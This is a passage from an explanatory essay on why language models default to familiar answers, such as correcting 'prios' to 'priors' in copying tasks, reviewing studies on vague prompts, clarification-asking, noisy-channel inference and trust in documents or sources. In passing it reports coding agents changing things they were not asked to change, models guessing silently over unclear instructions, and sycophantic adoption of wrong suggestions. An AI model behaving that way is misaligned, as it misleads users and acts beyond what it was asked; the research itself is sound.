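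They also trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the models' internal activity. Underspecified prompts had little effect on the classifiers' accuracy, and the drop in performance appeared mainly in the final layers. A poor result under an underspecified prompt therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to work out the answer.

The plot can mislead if vague wording helps for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) examined programming problems that models solved only after the wording became vaguer. In 27% of these cases, the vaguer version had renamed a variable that was leading the model to a memorised wrong solution, and in another 27% it had replaced specialised terms. The same problem could arise in Memo Trap if an experimenter changed the wording of the quotation as well as the instruction.

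Adding detail to an instruction can also make it harder to follow. In *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), models met unstated requirements 41.1% of the time, but stating every requirement didn't consistently help. Long lists were harder for the models to follow, and some requirements conflicted. The most exact version of an instruction should therefore be short.

### What happens at the exact end

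Nobody seems to have run this procedure on Resisting Correction, but several experiments have varied how clearly other tasks are worded. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents (models that can run commands as well as write text) 69 maintenance jobs, such as deleting an old branch of a code repository. They worded each job 32 ways, varying how clearly they stated the action, the target and the possible damage, but kept the files, the tools and the correct action the same.

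How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered most. When it gave the target's full name, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. When it used a phrase like "the old one", they did so in only 8.6% of runs, and in 75.1% they changed something they shouldn't have. Unclear wording can evidently cause most of the errors in a task. But nearly a third of the runs went wrong even when the target was named. Some of those prompts were vague about the intended action, so that fraction isn't a clean measure of error under exact wording.

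Informal wording is less of a problem than missing information. *SynthDCB* (2026) tested nine models on controlling devices, with instructions in eight styles. Direct instructions worked best. Colloquial instructions, which kept the concrete requirements, lowered the average success rate, but only instructions that left details unstated lowered it sharply. The success rate of OpenAI's Astra was 36.3 percentage points lower with this implicit style than with the standard template. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that stating the success criteria explicitly also made agents more consistent when they repeated a task.

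The closest evidence that errors persist under exact wording comes from a football game with altered rules. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) described penalty shoot-outs in which, for example, a team scored by missing the net. The prompt stated the rules and listed every shot, so the model only had to count. The two reasoning models were right 100% of the time. The twelve others were right about 90% of the time and made more mistakes when the rules changed. Some of their mistakes may have been slips in counting. The wording wasn't perfect either, since the template has each side shoot five times and then adds that a side can shoot only once in a match. This probably did no harm, but it shows how easily a prompt meant to be exact can contain an inconsistency.

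### One input, two instructions

Another design tests whether the instruction affects the answer at all. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave models the same input with two instructions, a standard one and one that conflicts with the usual goal of the task. The second instruction was to choose an incorrect option for multiple-choice questions, give the opposite of the text's true sentiment for sentiment classification, and give twice the correct answer for arithmetic word problems.

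Farajidizaji and Raina tested five sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Each task had three datasets and three wordings of each instruction. For multiple choice and sentiment, they compared the model's probabilities for the permitted answers at the first token. For arithmetic, they let the model write a response and took the last number in it.

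Their main measure is the instruction-following failure rate. Of the items a model gets right under the standard instruction, this is the share on which the model repeats the same answer under the conflicting one. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and still gives the correct answer to 60 of those 80 when told not to, its failure rate is 60 ÷ 80, or 75%. Leaving out the other 20 matters because a model that doesn't know the answer may give a wrong one without trying to.

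The table shows the failure rates in per cent, averaged over the three wordings.

| Task and dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: RACE-Middle | 96 | 98 | 81 | 25 | 4 |
| Multiple choice: ARC-Challenge | 80 | 92 | 36 | 20 | 1 |
| Multiple choice: OpenBookQA | 71 | 84 | 31 | 16 | 1 |
| Sentiment: Multi-class Sentiment | 96 | 90 | 29 | 20 | 3 |
| Sentiment: Rotten Tomatoes | 94 | 84 | 37 | 50 | 9 |
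| Sentiment: FinancialPhraseBank | 98 | 94 | 33 | 57 | 2 |
| Arithmetic: MAWPS | 61 | 24 | 25 | 4 | 6 |
| Arithmetic: Calc-asdiv-a | 60 | 24 | 30 | 6 | 1 |
| Arithmetic: MultiArith | 61 | 22 | 20 | 5 | 18 |

The smallest models could often do the ordinary task, but they almost always kept doing it when told to do something else. On sentiment, the 0.8B model was right 82% to 93% of the time under the standard instruction, and it still gave the true sentiment on at least 94% of those items when told to reverse it. The 27B model failed less than 10% of the time on eight of the nine datasets. This is the opposite of the trend in the Inverse Scaling Prize, although the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison.

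Some of the middle figures are hard to interpret. A model that picked one of four options at random would fail 25% of the time, which is the 9B model's failure rate on RACE-Middle. In sentiment, which has two labels, random picking would give 50%. In arithmetic, a model that returns neither the original answer nor its double avoids a "failure" without following the instruction, so the 2B model's 24% may reflect bad arithmetic as much as obedience. On MultiArith, the 0.8B model solved only about 16 of the 180 problems in the first place.

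The wording had a very large effect on some models. For the 9B model on FinancialPhraseBank, the standard deviation across the three wordings was 47 points. With only three values between 0 and 100, the best and worst wordings must have differed by at least 80 points. One wording instructs the model to classify the sentiment, "then return the opposite sentiment". A model could treat this as two steps and give the true label first, which would count as its answer because only the first token is scored. The prompt also requires a single word, which makes that reading less natural but still possible. Farajidizaji and Raina report only the mean and spread, not a score for each wording, so this explanation is a guess. Still, because the results varied so much with the wording, the average of 57% can't be the model's fixed tendency to ignore instructions.

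Because the input is the same in both conditions, a difficult text, a rare word or an awkward token split can't by itself explain a difference between them. In the copying task, the two instructions might be "copy the input character by character" and "copy the input and correct any misspelling". If the model writes "prios" under the first and "priors" under the second, the instruction controls the word. If it writes "priors" both times, the instruction has no visible effect.

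Farajidizaji and Raina acknowledge that the design doesn't explain why an instruction has no effect. A model that keeps giving the right answer may have misread the request. It may have judged, reasonably, that few people want wrong answers and that the instruction was probably a mistake. The familiar question format may have triggered its usual response, or training may have rewarded correct answers regardless of the prompt. The model may even have understood the instruction but failed at the extra step, since doubling a number is more work than reporting it. As a positive control for this last possibility, the experimenter could tell the model that the correct option is B and ask for any other letter, which requires no knowledge of the subject.

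### Asking or guessing

A model that is unsure what "repeat" means may answer without asking, so the lack of a question is weak evidence that it saw only one reading. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though these figures somewhat overstate their ability to detect ambiguity because many also called clear questions ambiguous. When simply asked to answer, the models nearly always did, and even those that asked most often sought clarification on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

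Newer agents also choose between readings of an unclear instruction without saying so. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) took 51 data-analysis tasks and hid which column the agent should predict by renaming it, adding an equally plausible decoy and removing the clues from the prompt. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, built a working prediction for the wrong column in 39% to 63% of runs without flagging the problem. When the models could ask one question first, this fell to between 2% and 24%. So most of these errors came from missing information, which the models could use when they got it.

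Knowing when to ask was harder. Under a prompt that discouraged needless questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on 94% of the tasks with a hidden column and on none of the clear ones, which is close to ideal. But in a second set of tasks, where the prompt left out how the work would be scored, GPT-5.4 never asked when needless questions were discouraged. Encouraging questions produced many unnecessary ones. *CONTRA* (2026) also reports that coding agents often miss necessary questions when left to decide whether to ask.

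In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026), models built structures from coloured blocks, following instructions from two speakers who sometimes left out a colour or a number. The obvious guess was always right for one speaker but wrong for 8 of the other's 12 incomplete instructions. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. If p is the chance that the guess is right, guessing earns 20p − 10 on average, while asking earns 5 if the model then builds correctly. Asking is therefore better when p is below 0.75, so a good player would question the second speaker but not the first.

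No model did this. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions and got 73.1% of the structures right. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked each speaker about 12 questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 asked 8.5 and 9.5, with accuracies of 85.6% and 89.4%. All three models were more than 95% accurate on complete instructions in a version of the game without questions, so they could build the structures.

The software around a model also affects how often it asks for clarification. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, the same OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own coding tool and 10.5% in another. Telling a model to ask also works. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told agents to clarify 100 incomplete software requests before starting work. GPT-6 Astra then scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.3%. These scores show that current models can find out what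 someone means, but not that they would do so unprompted.

Like models, people may not ask about unclear instructions. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working together on a building task rarely asked about ambiguous wording directly, though a language model given the same dialogue did in one case. People often leave things unsaid because the other person can work them out.

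In the copying task, the model cannot ask what the instruction means, because the prompt ends partway through the output and the scoring rule compares two words. An experimenter could instead run the task as a chat and allow a question. Another option is to have the model list the possible readings of the request with an answer for each, as Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to do in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*. If the model lists "prios" for an exact copy and "priors" for a cleaned-up one, it has both readings available, and the experimenter can tell it which to use. If it still writes "priors" after being told to copy exactly, unclear wording is no longer a good explanation. The experimenter should run the same check on unambiguous instructions, since a model asked for several readings may invent some.

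## Testing whether the model discounts surprising text in proportion to its doubt

If a model still writes "priors" for "prios" after the experimenter has checked the scoring and made the instruction exact, it may be sensibly guessing that "prios" is a typo. People frequently mistype words, and a reader who took every odd word as intended would often misunderstand them. Researchers use the term noisy-channel inference for working out what someone meant from what they wrote, allowing for errors. The theory predicts numerically how much a reader should doubt the text, so an experimenter can compare the model's behaviour with those predictions.

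### The odds of a slip

Either the writer meant "priors" and slipped, or the writer meant "prios". Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives each possibility a score. The score multiplies the chance that the writer would intend that word by the chance that this intention would put "prios" on the page. Dividing one score by the other gives the odds:

odds in favour of "priors" = (prior of "priors" × chance of the slip) ÷ prior of "prios"

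Strictly, the divisor should also include the chance of typing "prios" correctly, but that is close to 1.

Suppose "priors" has a probability of 0.01 at this point in the sentence, people mistype it as "prios" once in 1,000 times, and "prios" itself has a prior of 0.0000001. The numerator is then 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, so the odds are 100 to 1 that the writer meant "priors".

Changing any of these numbers can reverse the conclusion. In a document about a company called Prios, the prior for "Prios" might be 0.001, which would make the odds 100 to 1 that the writer meant it. Larger slips are also less likely. Typing "prices" for "priors" takes two wrong letters, which might happen one time in a million. If "prices" has a prior of 0.001, the odds are 100,000 to 1 that the writer meant it, even if the sentence makes little sense. A rational reader therefore considers how likely the slip is as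 well as how surprising the word is.

### Doubt about what the user wants

In a copying task, even complete certainty that "prios" is a typo doesn't justify correcting it. A clerk who has to reproduce a letter exactly must reproduce its mistakes. "Priors" is the right output only if the word is a slip and the user also wants slips corrected:

chance that "priors" is right = chance of a typo × chance that the user wants typos corrected

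With a 99% chance of a typo and a 10% chance that the user wants corrections, the result is 9.9%, so the model should copy. Raising the first figure to 100% changes the result only to 10%. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, correcting makes sense only when the result exceeds 50%, which can't happen while the second figure is below 50%. (Unequal costs would move that threshold.)

A rational explanation of the copying error therefore requires doubt about what the user wants as well as doubt about the word. The first doubt is reasonable when the instruction is "Repeat the input", but much less so when it is "Copy the input character by character and change nothing".

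The explanation is even less plausible for the other two Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. Someone who asks for a quote ending in "heavy" is unlikely to have mistyped "fonder", and a typo could not turn an ordinary question about π into one that redefines it as 462. The whole request could still be a mistake, but a model would need some reason to treat it as one.

A user who asks a factual question normally wants the true answer, so doubting a document is a good enough reason to depart from it. Factual questions are therefore better than copying tasks for testing whether a model discounts rationally, but the results may not carry over to copying.

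### Implausible sentences

The best-known evidence in people comes from Gibson and colleagues (2013), who studied sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter". Readers often take this to mean that the daughter received the candle, as if the writer had left out "to". They make this correction less often for "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", even though it describes the same absurd event. This is probably because the writer would have had to add "to" by mistake, and people expect writers to drop a word more often than they add one.

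Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, repeated the experiment with a version of ChatGPT from December 2022. They ran each of 20 sentences 1,000 times and asked whether the daughter had received something. ChatGPT gave the repaired reading for 92% of the implausible sentences with a missing "to" and 56% of those with an extra one. The open model Vicuna gave it for 54% and 47%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. So an early chatbot already adjusted its reading to the kind of error, though this is weak evidence about current models.

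Researchers still disagree about the human result. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy-Channel Inference* notes that the repaired readings might arise while people read the sentence or only afterwards, when they answer the question. A different illusion provides more precise support. Most people accept "More students have been to Russia than I have" until they try to say what it compares. In *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025) collected ratings of such sentences from 494 people. The researchers estimated how likely each possible intended meaning was and how easily it could turn into the odd sentence. The product of the two estimates predicted small differences in how acceptable people found different versions.

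### ClashEval

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), the fullest early test of discounting in language models, used documents with altered facts. It reports 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, though its counts by subject add up to 1,278. Each model first answered a question without a document, to establish its prior answer, and then answered it again with a relevant document.

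They changed the answer in the document by varying amounts. For doses, records and news figures, they multiplied the true number by each of ten factors between 0.1 and 10. They shifted years by up to a century. For names, they made a slight, a significant and a comical change, so that "Bob Green" became "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

The table shows what six models did when only one of the two answers was correct, in per cent.

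| Model | Wrong document: followed it | Wrong document: kept own right answer | Wrong document: gave neither | Right document: followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 10.2 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 16.3 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 12.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 6.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 13.7 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 26.3 | 79.3 |

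Claude Opus and GPT-4o followed correct documents almost equally often, but Opus followed wrong ones only about half as often as GPT-4o did. Opus was therefore better at telling correct documents from wrong ones, not just more reluctant to use documents.

All the models followed the document less as its answer moved further from the original. For example, GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum dose of olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg, and the correct answer was 30. The model gave the document's answer when it was 30 or 45, but went back to 20 when it was 3, 12 or 300.

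A rational reader could behave in much the same way. Before seeing the document, such a reader might give 20 mg a probability of 0.8, 45 mg a probability of 0.01 and 300 mg a probability of 0.00001. The reader might also believe that documents are right 95% of the time and that a wrong one is equally likely to contain any of 20 wrong values, so each has a probability of 0.0025. If the document lists 45 mg, the score for 45 mg is 0.01 × 0.95, or 0.0095, and the score for 20 mg is 0.8 × 0.0025, or 0.002. This favours 45 mg by almost 5 to 1. If the document lists 300 mg, the same calculation favours 20 mg by about 210 to 1.

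Wu and colleagues also compared the probability of the prior answer with the rate of following the document, using the models whose token probabilities are available. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, so models followed the document less often when they were more confident in their prior answer. At the steepest slope, a model that was ten percentage points more confident followed the document 4.5 percentage points less often.

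GPT-4 followed the document less often overall with a loose prompt to use reasonable judgement than with a strict prompt to rely only on the document. Its confidence in its own answer also mattered more with the loose prompt. This fits the rational account, because a user who gives the loose prompt wants the model to correct the document.

Two features of the test make it hard to say whether the amount of discounting was right. Each numerical question came with ten altered documents, a much higher error rate than in ordinary use, so a model that relied on documents to a sensible degree would still appear to rely on them too much. Some of the labels are also doubtful, so an answer's distance from the label does not always measure its error. One printed example gives 49.45 seconds as the correct Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating, which would require a speed of more than 700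 km/h.

Even so, GPT-4o's confidence carried useful information that its final answers did not fully reflect. Wu and colleagues tried keeping the model's original answer whenever it had a higher average token probability than the answer given with the document, and accuracy rose from 61.5% to 69.3%. Comparing percentile ranks instead of raw probabilities raised it to 75.4%, though the model then rejected more correct documents. Some of the gain reflects the unusual number of wrong documents.

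An altered passage can also contain clues that it was altered. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped the answer inside an existing passage, and models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support a false answer, and models adopted that answer about 96% of the time. The proposed reason for the difference is that after a swap, the rest of the passage still fits the original answer. *ClashEval* swapped answers too, so some of its models' resistance may have come from this mismatch rather than from how surprising the new answer was.

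*When to Trust Context* (2025) uses a similar design, with four grades of contradiction from subtle to blatant. Finer grades measure surprise better but don't separate it from reliability. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) makes the underlying point that when a system combines a model's memory with retrieved documents, the distance between the two sources doesn't show which one is right. Its method sets the documents' reliability separately, and at 0.99 the system goes back to following them.

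### Errors with nothing in doubt

A model can also favour familiar text even when it has no reason to doubt the input. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages written in rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Each coded letter stands for one real letter, so each message has only one correct answer. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

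The likely sentences came from a news site. McCoy and colleagues made less likely ones by replacing some words with unusual alternatives of the same length in letters and tokens. They then shuffled the words of those sentences to make the least likely set. In a separate test, GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words correctly, so missing information about letters can't explain the gap.

One coded message read "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", but GPT-4 decoded "Annathon" as "Annabeth" and "Copyright" as "Prophetic". "Copyright" and "Prophetic" differ in all nine positions, so if the person who encoded the message had meant "Prophetic", they would have had to get nine letters in a row wrong. At one slip per 1,000 letters, the probability of that is about 1 in 10²⁷.

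McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with the same theorem that describes noisy-channel inference. The prior helps to choose the answer only when imperfect decoding leaves more than one candidate open. Suppose the decoding step gives "Annathon" a score of 0.9 and "Annabeth" 0.01, but their priors are 0.0000001 and 0.0001. Multiplying each score by its prior puts "Annabeth" ahead by about 11 to 1.

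The doubt here is about the model's own working, so a more reliable procedure, such as decoding one letter at a time or running a short program, should help. Information about how careful the writer was should make no difference. In the copying task, the random-string control checks for this problem.

The pattern also appears in tasks other than ciphers. GPT-4 reversed the order of a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it wasn't. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a letter-counting test in which GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write 30 more often.

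Reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it used more reasoning tokens on unlikely answers. Token counts can show that one task is harder than another even when accuracy is nearly the same. When o1 built acronyms, it scored 100% using the first letters of words and 99.9% using the second letters, but it used far more tokens on the less common second-letter version.

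Newer evidence suggests that extra work can make a model rely more on plausibility. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini on plausible and implausible sentences, with and without a second task involving arithmetic. With the second task, all the models answered "no" more often when asked whether an implausible sentence meant what it literally said. The arithmetic is no evidence that the writer made a mistake, so noisy-channel inference alone doesn't explain the change. The models may have relied on plausibility instead of fully working out the sentence.

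### A fixed blend also gives a smooth curve

A model that departs from the text more often as the text gets more surprising looks as if it is weighing evidence. But a much simpler process produces the same pattern. Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*, treat a language model's output as a blend of two predictors. One takes the whole prompt into account, and the other continues the familiar pattern:

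blended probability ∝ (context-driven probability)^γ × (prior-driven probability)^(1−γ)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the context.

With γ = 0.5, the blended odds are the square root of the product of the two predictors' odds. If the context-driven predictor gives odds of 99 to 1 for "prios" and the prior-driven one gives odds of 1,000 to 1 for "priors", the blended odds for "prios" are √(99 × 0.001), or about 0.31, so the model writes "priors" about three times out of four. If the prior-driven odds against an unusual word are only 10 to 1, the blended odds for that word are √(99 × 0.1), or about 3.1, so the model usually copies it.

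Words between these two would give intermediate results, so errors would increase smoothly with surprise even though γ stayed the same and the calculation included no estimate of the chance of a slip. A shallow curve would be only weak evidence of a fixed blend. A fixed blend does respond less sharply to a change in the prior than rational weighting does, but doubt about the user's wishes would flatten the rational curve too.

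Douglas and colleagues use the formula to undo the blend. Their method, prior-aware decoding, runs the model once on the full prompt and once with the instruction removed. It then compares the logits, which are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

adjusted logit = logit with instruction + α × (logit with instruction − logit without instruction)

The number α sets how far the adjustment pushes toward the instruction. If the blend is correct and the prompt without the instruction isolates the prior-driven part, the ideal value is (1−γ) ÷ γ, which is 1 in the "prios" example. The adjustment then squares the odds of 0.315 and divides by 0.001, which recovers the context-driven odds of 99 to 1.

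They tested the method on 11 older models and four tasks, three of them from the Inverse Scaling Prize. With α set to 2, the probability of a correct completion rose in 41 of the 44 combinations of model and task. On Redefine, Mistral 7B rose from 55.7% to 87.2%. On Pattern Match Suppression, Llama 2 13B rose from 4.1% to 46.5%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct fell from 28.5% to 24.4%.

The gains show that the instruction had moved the probabilities in the right direction even when the model still gave the familiar answer. Douglas and colleagues also measured how much removing the instruction changed the model's next-token probabilities, on a scale from 0 (identical predictions) to 1 (no overlap), and the average for Redefine was only 0.12. The method can change the model's answer by amplifying even a small shift in the right direction.

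The success of prior-aware decoding doesn't prove that models contain two predictors. A rational reader who gave an odd instruction only a little weight would also shift slightly towards the instructed answer, and amplifying that shift would make the instructed answer the most likely one. The method can show that the instruction affected the model's predictions, but not whether giving it so little weight was justified.

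### Keeping the surprise fixed and changing the source

We can distinguish the two accounts by keeping the text the same and changing only the reliability of its source. A rational reader should trust a surprising statement more when it comes from a careful source. A fixed blend would give the statement the same weight regardless of source, because the statement is just as surprising.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues ran this contrast with exact numbers in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026). They gave four-option multiple-choice questions to two small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. In the prompt, they told the model which option a predictor had picked, how accurate the predictor was, and that, when wrong, it chose evenly among the three incorrect options. They tried nine accuracies on 200 questions per model, keeping the question and the suggested option the same.

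The size of the correct response follows from the description. Call the accuracy r. If the suggested option is right, the predictor names it with probability r. If some other option is right, the predictor names the suggested one with probability (1−r) ÷ 3. The odds on the suggested option should therefore change by this factor:

3r ÷ (1−r)

At 25% accuracy the factor is 1, so the suggestion provides no information. At 75% it is 9, and below 25% the suggestion is evidence against the option. The table gives the average change in the natural logarithm of the odds.

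| Stated accuracy | Correct change | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | rules the option out | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |

Both models moved towards the suggested option even when the predictor was useless or always wrong. With a predictor that was 25% accurate, Qwen went from choosing the suggested option in 49% of answers to 85%, and Gemma from 49% to 72%. The predictor's reliability affected how far the models moved, but too little. Between 5% and 95% accuracy, the correct change rises by 5.89. Qwen's rose by 1.46, about a quarter of that, and Gemma's by 0.40, about 7%.

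Qwen's result is almost exactly right when the source is 95% reliable. An experimenter who tested only such a source would have concluded that the model weighs evidence correctly, so a proper test needs several levels of reliability, including one at which the source is worthless.

When told directly that a professor thought a certain option was wrong, the models lowered that option's log-odds, by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. A predictor that is never right also rules out the option it picks, but the models didn't infer this. They discounted a suggestion more when its source was described in words than when its accuracy was given as a percentage. When the suggestion came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average change was only about +0.44 in both models. Some of the misplaced trust may therefore reflect trouble turning a stated accuracy into evidence. A model might also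 reason that nobody would mention a useless predictor unless its answer mattered.

The effect of confidence in *ClashEval* is consistent with rational discounting, but it would also appear if every suggestion added the same amount to the log-odds of the suggested answer. Guo and colleagues found roughly this pattern, on average, in a separate test with hints from a professor, a friend or a dog, for answers with starting probabilities between 10% and 90%. Adding 2.7 to the log-odds raises an answer's probability from 50% to 94%, but from 10% to only 62%. A model that is confident in its own answer would therefore accept a suggestion less often, even if it gave every source the same weight.

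Larger models at least respond in the right direction. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra. They took questions that each model had answered correctly, added a claim supporting a wrong option, and said that the claim's source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy rose. Because the claim stayed the same, surprise alone can't explain the increase.

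That rules out a blend with a completely fixed weight, but it doesn't show that the models gave the source the right weight, because the researchers didn't compare the size of the effect with Bayes' rule. Even the least accurate source, at 20%, is informative on questions with many options. With ten options and evenly spread errors, its choice of an answer multiplies that answer's odds by 2.25. It would also be useful to test a source at chance level and one below it.

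The models also differed in how readily they updated. In a broader comparison that included correct suggestions, Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's 98% of the time. Opus 5 did so 21% and 27% of the time. Opus 5 rarely adopted suggestions even from credible sources, so a low rate of following bad suggestions doesn't by itself show that a model discounts in proportion to its doubt.

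A model can also respond rationally to a source's reliability in one way but not another. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) told models the rate of some event and then showed them outcomes that contradicted it. An ideal reader gives a statement from an unreliable source less weight at first and drops it once the evidence contradicts it. When asked to report the rate, Llama-3.1-8B did neither, Qwen3-8B dropped the statement without discounting it at first, and Gemma-3-12B discounted it but didn't drop it. Measuring only the first response would have made Gemma look rational and Qwen not, while measuring only the later response would have done the reverse.

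The same paper expresses the strength of a model's prior as a number of observations. When no rate was stated, Llama's prior was equivalent to 887 observations and Qwen3-32B's to 7.9. Under the usual Bayesian formula, 16 new outcomes would get a weight of 16 ÷ (16 + 887), or about 2%, for Llama and 67% for Qwen3-32B. Both models could be updating smoothly, but Llama would look as if it were ignoring the evidence.

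Experiments with images can make evidence less reliable by making the picture harder to read, without telling the model how reliable it is. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) set a model's expectation about a colour against the colour in an image. In five of six models, the expectation had more influence as the colour became less clear. But a Bayesian prediction built from each model's own prior failed a calibration check, so the paper doesn't establish whether the increase was the right size. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) found that models were broadly consistent with Bayesian observers, but that models with high accuracy on a task did not always weight their evidence well.

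Whether the model reasons before answering also affects the result. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models across several families and release years failed to update accurately on evidence when they answered without reasoning. If a model discounts poorly with reasoning switched off, the experimenter should rerun the test with reasoning on before calling the behaviour a habit.

To run the reliability contrast on the copying task, the experimenter first has to specify what the user wants. The instruction could be to copy the sentence, correcting the typist's slips but keeping every word the typist meant. Doubt about whether the typist meant a word is then enough to justify correcting it. The prompt would also state the typist's error rate, which the experimenter would vary while keeping the sentence the same. Under the earlier priors, if the typist turns "priors" into "prios"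 once in 100 times, the odds that "prios" is a slip are 1,000 to 1. If the typist does so once in a million times, the odds are 1 to 10, and a rational model should keep "prios".

Telling the model that "prios" is deliberate would also remove the doubt, but it would give the model the answer. With the error rate, the model has to infer the answer, so the experimenter separately asks which word the careful typist probably meant, as a positive control. If the model answers "priors", it hasn't used the error rate, and the copying result can't show whether its corrections depend on doubt. If it answers "prios" but still writes "priors" in the copy, doubt about the typist can't be the reason.

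## Telling the model that the odd text is deliberate

An experimenter can also run an assurance test by adding a sentence such as "The unusual spelling is deliberate". A model that was correcting the spelling because it suspected a typo should then stop making most of its corrections.

### How much an assurance should change

With the earlier numbers, the odds were 100 to 1 in favor of a typo, a probability of about 99%. If the assurance that the text is deliberate divides those odds by 1,000, they fall to 1 to 10, or about 9%.

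"Prios" would then be the better output even for a user who wanted every typo corrected, provided that changing a deliberate spelling is as bad as leaving a typo. A model that always chose the more likely word would stop correcting, while one that chose each word with the probability it gave that word of being right would still correct about 9% of the time. If a model believes the assurance and still corrects half of the time, doubt about the spelling can't be the reason.

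A thousandfold change is a lot to expect from one sentence, though. By Bayes' theorem, an assurance multiplies the odds of a typo by this ratio:

chance of giving the assurance after a slip ÷ chance of giving it after choosing the spelling

Someone who points to "prios" and explains that it is a product name has almost certainly looked at the word, so the ratio might well be 1 in 1,000. A line at the top of a document saying that it contains no typos is much weaker evidence, because people write such lines without having found every typo. If the ratio is 1 in 20, the odds fall only to 5 to 1, which leaves an 83% chance of a typo. A rational reader would still correct the word, so the assurance should be about that particular word.

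If the assurance repeats the word "prios", however, the model may copy the word correctly only because it has just seen it again. This is the priming effect suspected in the experiment that redefined "letter" as "mouse". As a control, the experimenter can repeat the word without saying it is deliberate, for instance by adding "The sentence contains the five-letter word 'prios'". Only if the model corrects the word less often with the real assurance than with this control is the difference evidence that it responded to the assurance's meaning.

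An instruction to copy typos as they stand makes clear what the user wants, even though it leaves open whether an odd word is a typo. That should be enough for a copying task. In a maths problem, a user who mistyped a condition probably wants the answer to the problem they had in mind, so there is reason to doubt an odd condition unless the user says it is deliberate.

### Checking whether the model believed the assurance

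A model that keeps correcting the odd text after being told it is deliberate may not have believed the assurance. That is sometimes reasonable, because people do insist that a text is free of errors when it isn't. Without a way to check whether the model believed the assurance, a defender of the rational explanation could always claim that it still had doubts.

To check whether the assurance worked, the experimenter can give the model the same text and assurance in a separate conversation and ask how likely it is that the writer made a slip, as in the test with the careful typist. The conversation is separate because an answer given before the copy could influence the copy, and one given afterwards could just be a justification of it. If the model still puts the chance of a slip at 95%, the assurance has failed, and the remaining corrections are not evidence against rational discounting.

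The probability a model states may not be the one that affects its copying, so a single question is weak evidence. A better test uses several assurances, from a vague promise to a detailed explanation, and compares the model's stated chance that the odd text is a slip with how often it corrects the text. If the stated chance falls from 95% to 60% to 9% while the correction rate stays near 70%, the model can evidently use the assurances to answer a question but isn't using them when it copies.

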